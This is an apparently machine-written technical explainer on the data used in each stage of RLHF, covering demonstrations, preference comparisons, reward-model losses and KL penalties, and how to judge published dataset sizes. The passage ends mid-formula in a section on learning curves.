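# What data RLHF needs, and how to check a team's claim to have used it

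## What are the stages of RLHF, and what data does each one use?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers requests the way people prefer. The standard version has three stages. The first uses answers that people wrote, the second uses people's choices between answers, and the third uses requests alone.

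The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which they preferred, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained an agent to maximise it. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the fitted function supplied the reward throughout training.

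The standard example of RLHF for language models is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the size of the dataset used in each stage. The models are long obsolete, but teams still compare their own training to InstructGPT's three stages when they describe it.

### Before any feedback

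In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that Meta released in 2024. Given the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and some sentences later produces text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had put through post-training (the training that follows pretraining), names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

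The base model had the fact too. It lacked the habit of treating the line as a question.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model to answer prompts, which are the requests or conversations it must respond to. The training data is a set of demonstrations, each made up of a prompt and a good answer written by an annotator, a person paid to write or judge answers (OpenAI's word is "labeler"). SFT continues the base model's training on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective. Lambert explains that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the error calculation so that the model learns to write answers rather than requests.

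Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators. Their SFT training set has 12,725 prompts: 11,295 from the annotators and 1,430 from customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside developers use its models. The annotators had to write most of the prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The set contains somewhat fewer than 12,725 separate instructions, because annotators often supplied one instruction with several worked examples, and the team made multiple training items from it by sampling different examples.

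A demonstration shows one acceptable answer and gives no information about worse ones. People can also often recognise a good answer they could not have written themselves, and demonstrations do not use that ability.

### Reward modelling on comparisons

In the second stage, models that have already been through SFT write several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator ranks them. A comparison is a judgement of which of two answers is better, so a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. Their training set for this stage has 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties. A team that reports "data points" could mean either prompts or comparisons. Secondhand figures are also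 imprecise. Lambert puts both this stage and the next at roughly 100,000 prompts, about three times the number in OpenAI's own table.

The comparisons train a reward model. This is a language model whose last layer the developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number; it takes in a prompt with an answer and returns a score. The difficulty is that the annotators' rankings contain an order and no scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate players from the results of their games:

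P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means that annotators should prefer A about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 about 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts. Add 10 to every score and no prediction changes, so a lone score of 2.4 has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. (InstructGPT's developers shifted their scores until the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.)

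Training runs the formula backwards. The developers have the choices and lack the scores, so they look for the scores that make the choices most probable. For a prompt x, with y_w the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l the one that lost, the reward-model loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice, and taking its negative log makes the loss small when that probability is high. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, most strongly for pairs that the reward model ranked the wrong way round.

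Ouyang and colleagues average this loss over all the comparisons from one ranking and process them together. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset instead, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training pairs too closely to predict new ones well. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that people judge all answers on one scale, where each answer has a single strength. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, not a law of nature. If half the annotators prefer brief answers and the other half prefer long ones, the formula can only represent them as one annotator with no preference about length.

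### Reinforcement learning on bare prompts

In the third stage the developers go back to the SFT model and train it further. It now goes by the name of policy, the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions; here an action is a whole answer. The loop is short:

1. Draw a prompt from the dataset.
2. Let the policy write an answer.
3. Have the reward model score it.
4. Adjust the policy so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable.

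InstructGPT's developers did the last step with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The dataset for this stage is 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with **no human labels** such as demonstrations, rankings or ratings. The policy generated about 256,000 answers over the whole run, about eight per prompt, and the training did not require anyone to read any of them. Human judgement enters only through the reward model, which extrapolates from the rankings of the second stage.

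The policy does not maximise the raw score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average:

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In it, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model would have given it. The penalty is zero when these probabilities are equal and grows as the policy favours answers that the SFT model would rarely have written. The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If the policy has made each token of a 100-token answer 1.65 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm of the ratio is about 50 and the deduction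 is 50 × 0.02 = 1 point. That cancels the lead of an answer that annotators would prefer 73% of the time.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned mostly from answers that SFT models wrote, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike those answers. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure called over-optimisation.

InstructGPT's full objective has a third term, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Without this term, the models got worse on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation. The third stage therefore used a second kind of data, pretraining text, which also had no human labels.

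### One prompt through all three stages

Ouyang and colleagues include "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" among their sample prompts. The table treats this prompt as if it passed through every stage, though a real prompt need not. The answers and the ranking in the table are invented, but the counts are from InstructGPT.

| Stage | The record for this prompt | What a person added | Training prompts |
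|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The prompt, and one list of five ideas that begins "Ask to join a project outside your team" | The list | 12,725 |
| Reward modelling | The prompt, four lists from the model (A, B, C, D), and the order C, A, D, B | The order, which yields six comparisons | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | The prompt | Nothing | 31,144 |

During the third stage, the software also produces numbers for this prompt. The policy might write a new list, the reward model might score it 1.4, and the KL penalty might subtract 0.3, leaving a reward of 1.1. A team may well log all this, in hundreds of thousands of lines. None of it is the kind of human feedback described in the second row, because no annotator looked at the new list.

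A team can repeat the last two stages by collecting comparisons between answers from the newest policy, training a new reward model on them and running the reinforcement learning again. InstructGPT's developers did a little of this, though most of their comparisons came from SFT models.

### How practice in 2026 differs

Few frontier developers now follow this scheme unchanged. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the single pipeline of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to 2022–2023. By 2024 the open recipes had replaced the reward model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. They had also added reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparison with a known answer. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became central.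 The pattern in 2026 is to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

Recent technical reports fit that description. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) starts with SFT and then combines reinforcement learning with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that specialist "teacher" models assign to them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with SFT, continues with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then produces twelve specialists, which a last stage combines into one model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment.

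These reports keep the old stage names, but the work done in each stage varies. Beam's SFT phase is short and mainly fixes response formats and tool-call syntax, whereas Solar Open 2's SFT covers the full range of reasoning and agent tasks the model is meant to handle. The reward can also come from several sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback as one kind of reinforcement learning for language models, alongside verifiable rewards and rubrics (written criteria that another model applies as judge). A pipeline can therefore include both SFT and reinforcement learning without using any human comparisons.

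### Where a team can stop

Each stage produces a working model. A team that stops after the first stage has an assistant that can answer questions, and the team has used human data, perhaps thousands of carefully written demonstrations, but no one has compared any of the assistant's answers.

A team that stops after the second stage has rankings and a reward model, but its assistant's weights are the same as they were after the first stage. The reward model is a separate model, and it changes the assistant only if the team uses it to train the assistant further. The team can do this through reinforcement learning or a simpler method such as rejection sampling, which means generating several answers, keeping the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning the assistant on those.

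In 2022, annotators preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to its SFT-only counterpart about 73% of the time, so the later stages mattered a good deal. But a team could truthfully report that people's work went into the training whether it stopped at SFT, trained a reward model without using it, or ran all three stages.

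## What demonstrations does supervised fine-tuning need?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the demonstrated answers, including mistakes such as a wrong date and habits such as opening with flattery. A demonstration is therefore usable only if the developers would be happy for the finished model to answer similar questions with the same content, wording and format.

The prompt should contain everything the model will see in use, including earlier turns of the conversation, any document the user pasted in, and the tools the model may call. The answer should be complete and in its final form. Formatting should also be consistent across demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, found that using a single format for all tool calls was crucial to stable tool use.

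Each record also needs a few fields that are not used in training: who or what wrote the answer, where the prompt came from, what type of task it is, and what check the answer passed. Without these fields, a team cannot later tell how many separate requests its dataset contains or which tasks it covers.

### InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations

InstructGPT's annotators invented some of their 11,295 prompts freely and based others on the uses that customers had described when applying for access. That count is higher than the number of instructions they wrote, because an instruction with several worked examples yields several prompts. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to identify the sentiment of a tweet. If an annotator writes that instruction once and labels five tweets, the team gets five demonstrations, each with a different tweet as the question and the other four,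 already labeled, in the prompt.

Most of the demonstrated answers are short. The roughly eleven thousand annotator-written prompts average 437 tokens, but their answers average only 38, and half the answers have 18 tokens or fewer, about the length of a sentence. Answers to customers' prompts are longer, averaging 88 tokens.

To choose demonstration writers, Ouyang and colleagues gave each candidate a small set of sensitive prompts that needed a careful answer, scored the answers from 1 to 7, and looked for an average of about 6. They separately tested whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did. Testing both makes sense because writing and judging are different skills. For specialist tasks, the writer has to be able to do the task being demonstrated.

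The team trained for 16 passes (epochs) over the demonstrations, although validation loss, the model's error on demonstrations kept out of training, began to worsen after the first. Worsening validation loss is usually a reason to stop, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team continued and chose its final SFT model by reward score. A plausible explanation is that validation loss measures the probability the model assigns to one annotator's exact words, and a model can become overconfident in its own wording even as its answers improve.

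Even InstructGPT's "SFT-only" model depends partly on comparisons, because the reward model used to choose which version to keep was trained on them.

A team in 2026 should train for far fewer than sixteen epochs. Ettinger and colleagues train for two. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports tests on four customer datasets at the infrastructure company Baseten. Past about two epochs, validation loss got worse, judged quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not raise the best quality the models reached. When the model, data and tuning method were fixed, runs with lower validation loss mostly gave better answers, so the loss can help a team pick a learning rate. To decide when to stop training, a team should read the model's answers to unseen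 prompts.

### Coverage of the intended tasks

The best early evidence that a large number of demonstrations cannot make up for the wrong tasks also comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of language tasks. They used about a million examples of each, roughly eighty times the 12,725 demonstrations in their own set. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did slightly worse than the model trained on those demonstrations.

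The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Ettinger and colleagues measured coverage more directly. They added up to 100,000 demonstrations of one type to a base mix of 100,000, trained a model on the result, and compared its scores with those of a model trained on the base mix alone. In the experiments for their chat model, extra demonstrations of precise instruction following raised the score on IFEval, which tests this skill, from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered the score on a coding test from 23.2 to 14.6. Extra maths demonstrations raised the maths score from 6.6 to 14.2 and lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. A set can therefore have too small a share of one task type because it has so many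 demonstrations of another, and an average over all tasks will hide this.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible result in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. Simple measures of the breadth of task domains and the richness of individual examples explained most of the variation in validation loss across their experiments.

### A thousand or two million?

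Published counts differ by a factor of two thousand.

| Model | Demonstrations | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 | Hired annotators |
| LIMA (2023) | 1,000 | Forum users, wikiHow contributors, the researchers |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 27,540 | Hired annotators |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | Mostly other models |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2,268,468 | Mostly other models |

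The case for small sets rests on *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing task collection, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied on 65% of the prompts against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and on 43% against GPT-4. It also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated demonstrations.

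The researchers' explanation is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. They backed this with experiments on a smaller model. Increasing the training data up to sixteenfold, all from one filtered source, left the scores flat, while removing the quality filters cost half a point on a six-point scale. (LIMA also repeated InstructGPT's odd result: as training went on, its error on held-out text rose and its answers improved.)

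Meta's chat model used more demonstrations, though not vastly more. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its developers found many public datasets lacking in diversity and quality, so they had annotators write new demonstrations. They stopped at 27,540, having judged that tens of thousands were enough, and compared 180 of the human answers by hand with samples from the model. That comparison takes an afternoon and is a sensible way to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. Once reviewers no longer prefer the annotators' answers to the model's, another thousand of the same kind will probably add little.

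Both teams credit the quality of their data. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) call "quality" underspecified in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They sorted examples by several simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high groups, with about the same number of tokens in each. The share of an example's tokens that are in the answer predicted its usefulness better than the usual alternatives did. That share is about 90% in LIMA and about 8% in the annotator-written part of InstructGPT's set.

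LIMA shows that a strong base model can learn the manner of a helpful assistant from very little data, as judged by people or models asked which answers they prefer. It is much weaker evidence about whether the answers are right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations with models trained on 1,000 demonstrations of one specific task. On school maths problems, the task-specific model did far better, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-style answers, many of which were wrong.

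Olmo 3's developers wanted correct maths, working code and tool calls, and their mixing experiments show that demonstrations of those tasks improve the model's performance on them. The experiments do not show that two million demonstrations are needed, because they added at most 100,000 examples of a type at a time. The developers also describe their 100,000-example base mix for the reasoning model as a strong baseline in itself.

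The number of answers is also a poor measure of how much text a dataset contains, because answers vary in length. LIMA's 1,000 answers contain about 685,000 tokens, more than the roughly 623,000 in InstructGPT's 14,378 answers, which include the validation set. Other datasets are far larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the whole of Olmo 3's post-training and 37.5 billion for SmolTalk2, another open collection. LIMA's total, including prompts, is about 750,000.

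Repetition also makes demonstration counts harder to compare. Olmo 3 Think's largest source has 752,997 maths demonstrations, but it repeats each question sixteen times with different answers, so it has only about 47,000 separate questions. Olmo 3's developers also deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so the model had seen material much like demonstrations before supervised fine-tuning began, which the original GPT-3 had not.

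The number of demonstrations alone is weak evidence of whether a team had enough. The number of distinct prompts, the number of answer tokens and the spread across task types are better evidence.

### Answers from another model

Nothing in supervised fine-tuning requires the answers to come from the model in training. The loss needs only a prompt and a text to imitate, and a person, a forum or a stronger model can supply the text. (Comparisons are different, because their use is to show which of the policy's own likely answers people prefer.)

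Most of Olmo 3's demonstrations come from other models. For many coding prompts, the developers generated up to sixteen answers with the model QwQ-32B and kept those that passed automatic tests. For instruction following, they kept only answers that met every stated constraint. In the Baseten datasets, a model drafts an answer, an evaluator grades it and explains what is wrong, and the model revises until the answer passes. A company can build a very large set this way without anyone writing an answer. A figure like "two million demonstrations" then reflects the company's computing budget, and people may have contributed only to the prompts and the design of the checks.

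Answers generated by another model reflect that model's habits. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other developers and added a small set of prompts about Olmo's identity. They also removed answers with runaway repetition or unfinished reasoning, and requests the model could not fulfil, such as requests for images.

Imitation has a limit, whoever writes the answers, because demonstrations don't record which answers users prefer. Suppose one annotator answers a question about sleep in two sentences and another answers a similar question in two pages, both correctly. The model learns that both lengths occur, but not that most users would prefer the short answer.

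Olmo 3's developers had already put their reasoning model through SFT, and more fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. The same answers helped when the developers paired them with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model on the comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7.

### When a team can skip writing them

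A team that starts from a released chat model can often skip this stage because another developer has already done it. The model must still give usable answers to the intended prompts, so that annotators have something worth comparing. A team can also reuse public demonstrations or generate its own, if the licences allow it.

Where a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning may work directly on the base model, without SFT. Ettinger and colleagues trained their Olmo 3 RL-Zero models this way for maths, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. They built these models mostly as a research testbed, and their main chat and reasoning models still went through SFT.

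A team can less easily skip demonstrations of its own policies on what its assistant should refuse, when it should hand over to a person, and how it should handle a complaint. No public dataset contains these. LIMA's training set included 13 demonstrations of declining a harmful request, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

### Testing whether a set is large enough

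A team can settle the question of quantity for its own case by training on a quarter, a half and all of its demonstrations and comparing the three models on unseen prompts. A few details decide whether the result means anything:

- Draw the subsets by distinct instruction, keeping the proportions of task types. Otherwise the "quarter" may contain a version of nearly every instruction.
- Keep whole customers or sources out of training for the test, as Ouyang and colleagues did, so that near-copies of training prompts do not end up in it.
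- Use the same base model and tuning effort for each size, and choose each model's stopping point by its answers on a separate set of prompts.
- Report every task type separately.

In this invented example, a company has 8,000 demonstrations for a customer-service assistant, and judges mark answers to 200 unseen prompts of each type as acceptable or not.

| Task type | Demonstrations in full set | Trained on a quarter | Trained on half | Trained on all |
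|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 5,000 | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Ticket summaries | 1,600 | 71% | 79% | 81% |
| Refund calculations | 1,000 | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Complaints over several turns | 400 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Average, weighted by share of the set | 8,000 | 75% | 79% | 80% |

With 200 prompts, each task type's figure has a margin of error of about five to seven points, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The task types needed different amounts of data. Billing needed no more than a quarter of its demonstrations, and summaries levelled off at half. The figure for complaints is still rising steeply, which the weighted average obscures by suggesting that the company could have stopped at 4,000. The next few hundred demonstrations should all be for complaints.

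Performance on refund calculations has also levelled off, but it is too poor for release. More demonstrations of the same kind will not help. The company should check whether the existing answers contain wrong sums. If they do not, it should give the model a calculator or train it against an automatic check.

Real curves show the same shapes. In *SFT-TA* (2025), on the narrow task of finding themes in text, most of the gain came between 100 and 300 demonstrations, and going up to 900 mainly made results steadier. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports training on 10% to 100% of a dataset for extracting shared, unique and conflicting information. A quarter of the data gave most of the improvement. By then the curves for unique information and conflicts had both nearly levelled off, but F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 100%) was around 78–80% for unique information and only 48% for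 conflicts.

The test misses failures on any task absent from both the demonstrations and the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues found no gain from more single-question data, yet their model, LIMA, failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten live conversations. None of its 1,000 demonstrations had more than one turn. Adding 30 dialogues cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

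## What should a comparison record, and how many comparisons are enough?

A team needs only the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice to train a reward model on a comparison. It needs several more fields to check or reuse the data later, and it can rarely reconstruct them if it didn't record them at the time.

| Field | Invented example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with all earlier turns | "My kettle is full of limescale. What do I do?" | Training, and grouping pairs that share a prompt |
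| Both answers, in full | A: vinegar, with quantities and times. B: "Buy a descaler." | Training |
| Model behind each answer | A: policy of 17 March. B: SFT model | Checking that the answers resemble what the policy writes now |
| Choice | A | Training |
| Strength of the choice | "Much better" | Weighting, and picking clear cases for tests |
| Annotator | No. 31 | Finding one person's errors or habits |
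| Date | 24 March | Detecting drift |
| Version of the instructions | 4 | Telling changed rules from mistakes |

Each comparison should record which version of the labelling instructions the annotator followed, because the instructions can change. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of rules correctly could choose A under the first and B under the second for the same pair. Without a version field, anyone who merged the two batches would mistake this for carelessness.

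The date of each comparison matters because people's standards can also change while the rules stay the same. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used people's choices between summaries to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. In most batches they included pairs of summaries from the same two sources, and they tracked how often annotators preferred one source to the other. They needed dates to see that the rate stayed roughly constant.

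Some teams also ask annotators for their reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a bare choice gives too little information to train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of both answers before it picks a winner. With only two possible outcomes, a model can easily pick the right answer after a faulty critique, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice. Their training set has 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human-written critiques. They used these critiques to train a second model to list the points that a sound critique of each pair should cover. When the reward model chose correctly, it earned extra reward for covering those points accurately. On all seven benchmarks, it beat a baseline trained only on choices. Only a fifth of the pairs had written reasons, so a team need not pay annotators to explain every choice.

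### Pairs, rankings and scales

The simplest format is a pair, where the annotator reads two answers and picks one. Ranking several answers yields more comparisons for each request the annotator has to understand, but nine answers are harder to keep in mind than two.

Most teams that collect pairs also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points, an even number that leaves no room for a tie. HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, uses a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for answers of similar quality.

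Teams often discard the strength of a preference before training. Anthropic, for example, reduced its eight-point scale to a record of which answer won. Suppose the losing answer in one pair recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, while the losing answer in another only opens with a dull sentence. Both records now read "A beat B". If the reward model currently scores A one point higher than B in both pairs, the training loss is 0.31 for each, so training doesn't push the model to widen the first gap more than the second.

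The developers of Llama 2 kept some of this information. Their annotators marked each choice on a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure", and the team subtracted a margin m that was larger for stronger choices:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing answers. When the score gap is 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps lowering the dangerous answer's score after it has mostly stopped lowering the dull one's.

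Stiennon's team recorded annotators' confidence on a nine-point scale and found that leaving out low-confidence choices made the reward model worse, even though those choices improved it less than high-confidence ones did. The team found the scale more useful in testing, where they kept only the choices that a given annotator had made with enough confidence to be reliable.

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner, so ties don't fit it. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained a reward model partly on HelpSteer3 and dropped every pair scored 0, which left about 36,000 of the 40,000. A team could keep its ties out of training and use them to test the reward model instead. If the model scores one of two tied answers much higher than the other, it is probably rewarding something that the annotators did not care about, such as length. On a scale without a middle point, annotators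 who see a tie have to pick a winner arbitrarily, and those picks are recorded as if they were real preferences.

A comparison also records only which answer the labeller preferred, and Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong. The reward model can still learn from such a pair, but a team that wants to know whether its answers are good needs to have each one judged separately. In their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall score from 1 to 7 for each answer, plus yes-or-no marks for faults such as ignoring the instruction or inventing facts.

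Some teams collect only scores and derive the pairs from them, matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. This works only if all the judges mean the same thing by a score of 4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had both people and language models judge answers, and decided against scoring each answer separately because they could not hold the two groups to a shared standard. Asking which of two answers is better avoids most of that difficulty.

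### Conversations

In a conversation, the annotator usually judges only the last reply. Some teams ask for a choice at every turn and continue from the preferred answer, so five turns yield five comparisons. Each record then has to include all the earlier turns, because a request like "the second one, but shorter" can't be understood without them. Lambert warns that splitting long conversations into many training prompts can bias the data. The five records share a topic, an annotator and most of their text, and ten five-turn conversations can outweigh forty single-turn ones because they yield more comparisons.

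It is also unsettled who should judge. An annotator who writes the user's side of the conversation may favour the answer that agrees with them. A second person would not have that temptation, but would have to wait between turns, because the conversation cannot continue until someone has chosen a reply. Recording whether the judge also wrote the prompt takes almost no effort and lets a team look for the effect later.

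### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Pairs taken from a ranking are much less informative than the same number of separate judgements. If an annotator puts C above A and A above D, then C's win over D follows automatically. Three comparisons between neighbours fix the order of four answers, and eight fix the order of nine, so the other 28 pairs in a nine-answer ranking follow from those eight. Nine answers can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. Errors in the pairs are also correlated, because an annotator who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the 36 wrong.

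The reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs because a single pass used each answer from a nine-answer ranking in eight separate updates, scattered through the run. This was like training on each answer for eight epochs, and the model began to memorise particular answers instead of learning what makes answers good.

Processing each ranking as a unit stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on unseen comparisons. It also takes less compute, because the model processes each answer once instead of again for every pair. The team averaged the loss over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers has the same weight as a ranking of four, even though it contains more pairs.

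The same grouping must be kept when testing a reward model, with all pairs from one prompt in either the training set or the test set. A random split of the pairs could put "C beats A" and "A beats D" in the training set and "C beats D" in the test set. The reward model would then get the test pair right because of what it learned from the other two, even if it couldn't judge responses to a new prompt.

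### Published sizes

The published figures mix several units, and the range is enormous.

| Dataset | Size | Unit | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017), backflip | About 900 | Pairs of short video clips | One movement by one simulated robot |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | 64,832 | Pairs | Short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 | Prompts, each with a ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Answers to requests of many kinds |
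| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | About 160,000 | Pairs, often several from one conversation | Replies in open conversation |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | About 1.4 million | Pairs | Replies in open conversation |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | About 40,000 | Pairs, including ties | General, science, code and multilingual answers |
| Nemotron-Cascade (2025) | 82,000 | Pairs, some without a human choice | A mixture that includes HelpSteer3 |
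| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 26 million | Pairs, most of them selected by models | Public data from more than 40 sources |

Calling Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs "82,000 human preferences" would be false. About 46,000 come from HelpSteer3 and its smaller predecessor, HelpSteer2, for which people made the choices. The rest include pairs that Wang and colleagues made by having one model answer the real prompt and a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of it. The second answer is fluent but misses the point, so the team could label it the loser without asking anyone. Telling the stronger model to slip in subtle errors instead did not work. Because the stronger model wrote the losing answer, a reward model cannot identify the preferred answer just by recognising the better writer.

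### Why a backflip needs only 900

A backflip is a single behaviour, so the judge has one thing to look for, and most people would agree about which clip looks more like a backflip. The reward function only has to score that robot's movements. Nine hundred choices between clips took one person less than an hour.

Summarising is still one task, even though every post is different and a good summary has to be accurate, complete and readable. Stiennon's team narrowed the problem further by training on posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would matter less. A general assistant has to write stories, extract dates, explain tax rules and decline some requests, and each of these has its own standard for a good answer. A reward model trained only on ninety thousand comparisons of summaries could not reliably judge most of these answers.

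A large total can therefore include very few examples of a particular task. Of the customer prompts that InstructGPT's annotators ranked, 45.6% were for open-ended writing and 1.9% were for extracting information from a text. If the same shares hold for the 26,584 customer prompts in the training set, about 12,000 were for writing and about 500 for extraction. A company that only needed extraction could have collected a thousand well-chosen prompts and covered that task better than OpenAI did.

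Learning carries over between similar tasks, so a team doesn't have to start from scratch each time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model on the Reddit comparisons, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). But news summaries are much like Reddit summaries, so this result is no reason to expect the same on code review.

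Wang and colleagues' experience suggests that tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough for a general assistant today if the reward model starts from a strong 72-billion-parameter chat model. After reinforcement learning against their reward model, their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges open-ended answers, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. The same training cut its score for following exact instructions from 66.3 to 45.5. The team blames overlap between its training prompts and the test prompts, and a reward model that favoured qualities people like over strict compliance. The 82,000 pairs were therefore enough to improve open-ended answers but did not help the model follow exact instructions, and more of the same pairs would probably not have changed that.

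### Reading a learning curve

Training on growing fractions of the data can show whether there are enough comparisons, as it can for demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 with reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

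If the gain per doubling stays constant, going from n comparisons to n′ adds roughly

1.1 × log₂(n′ / n) points

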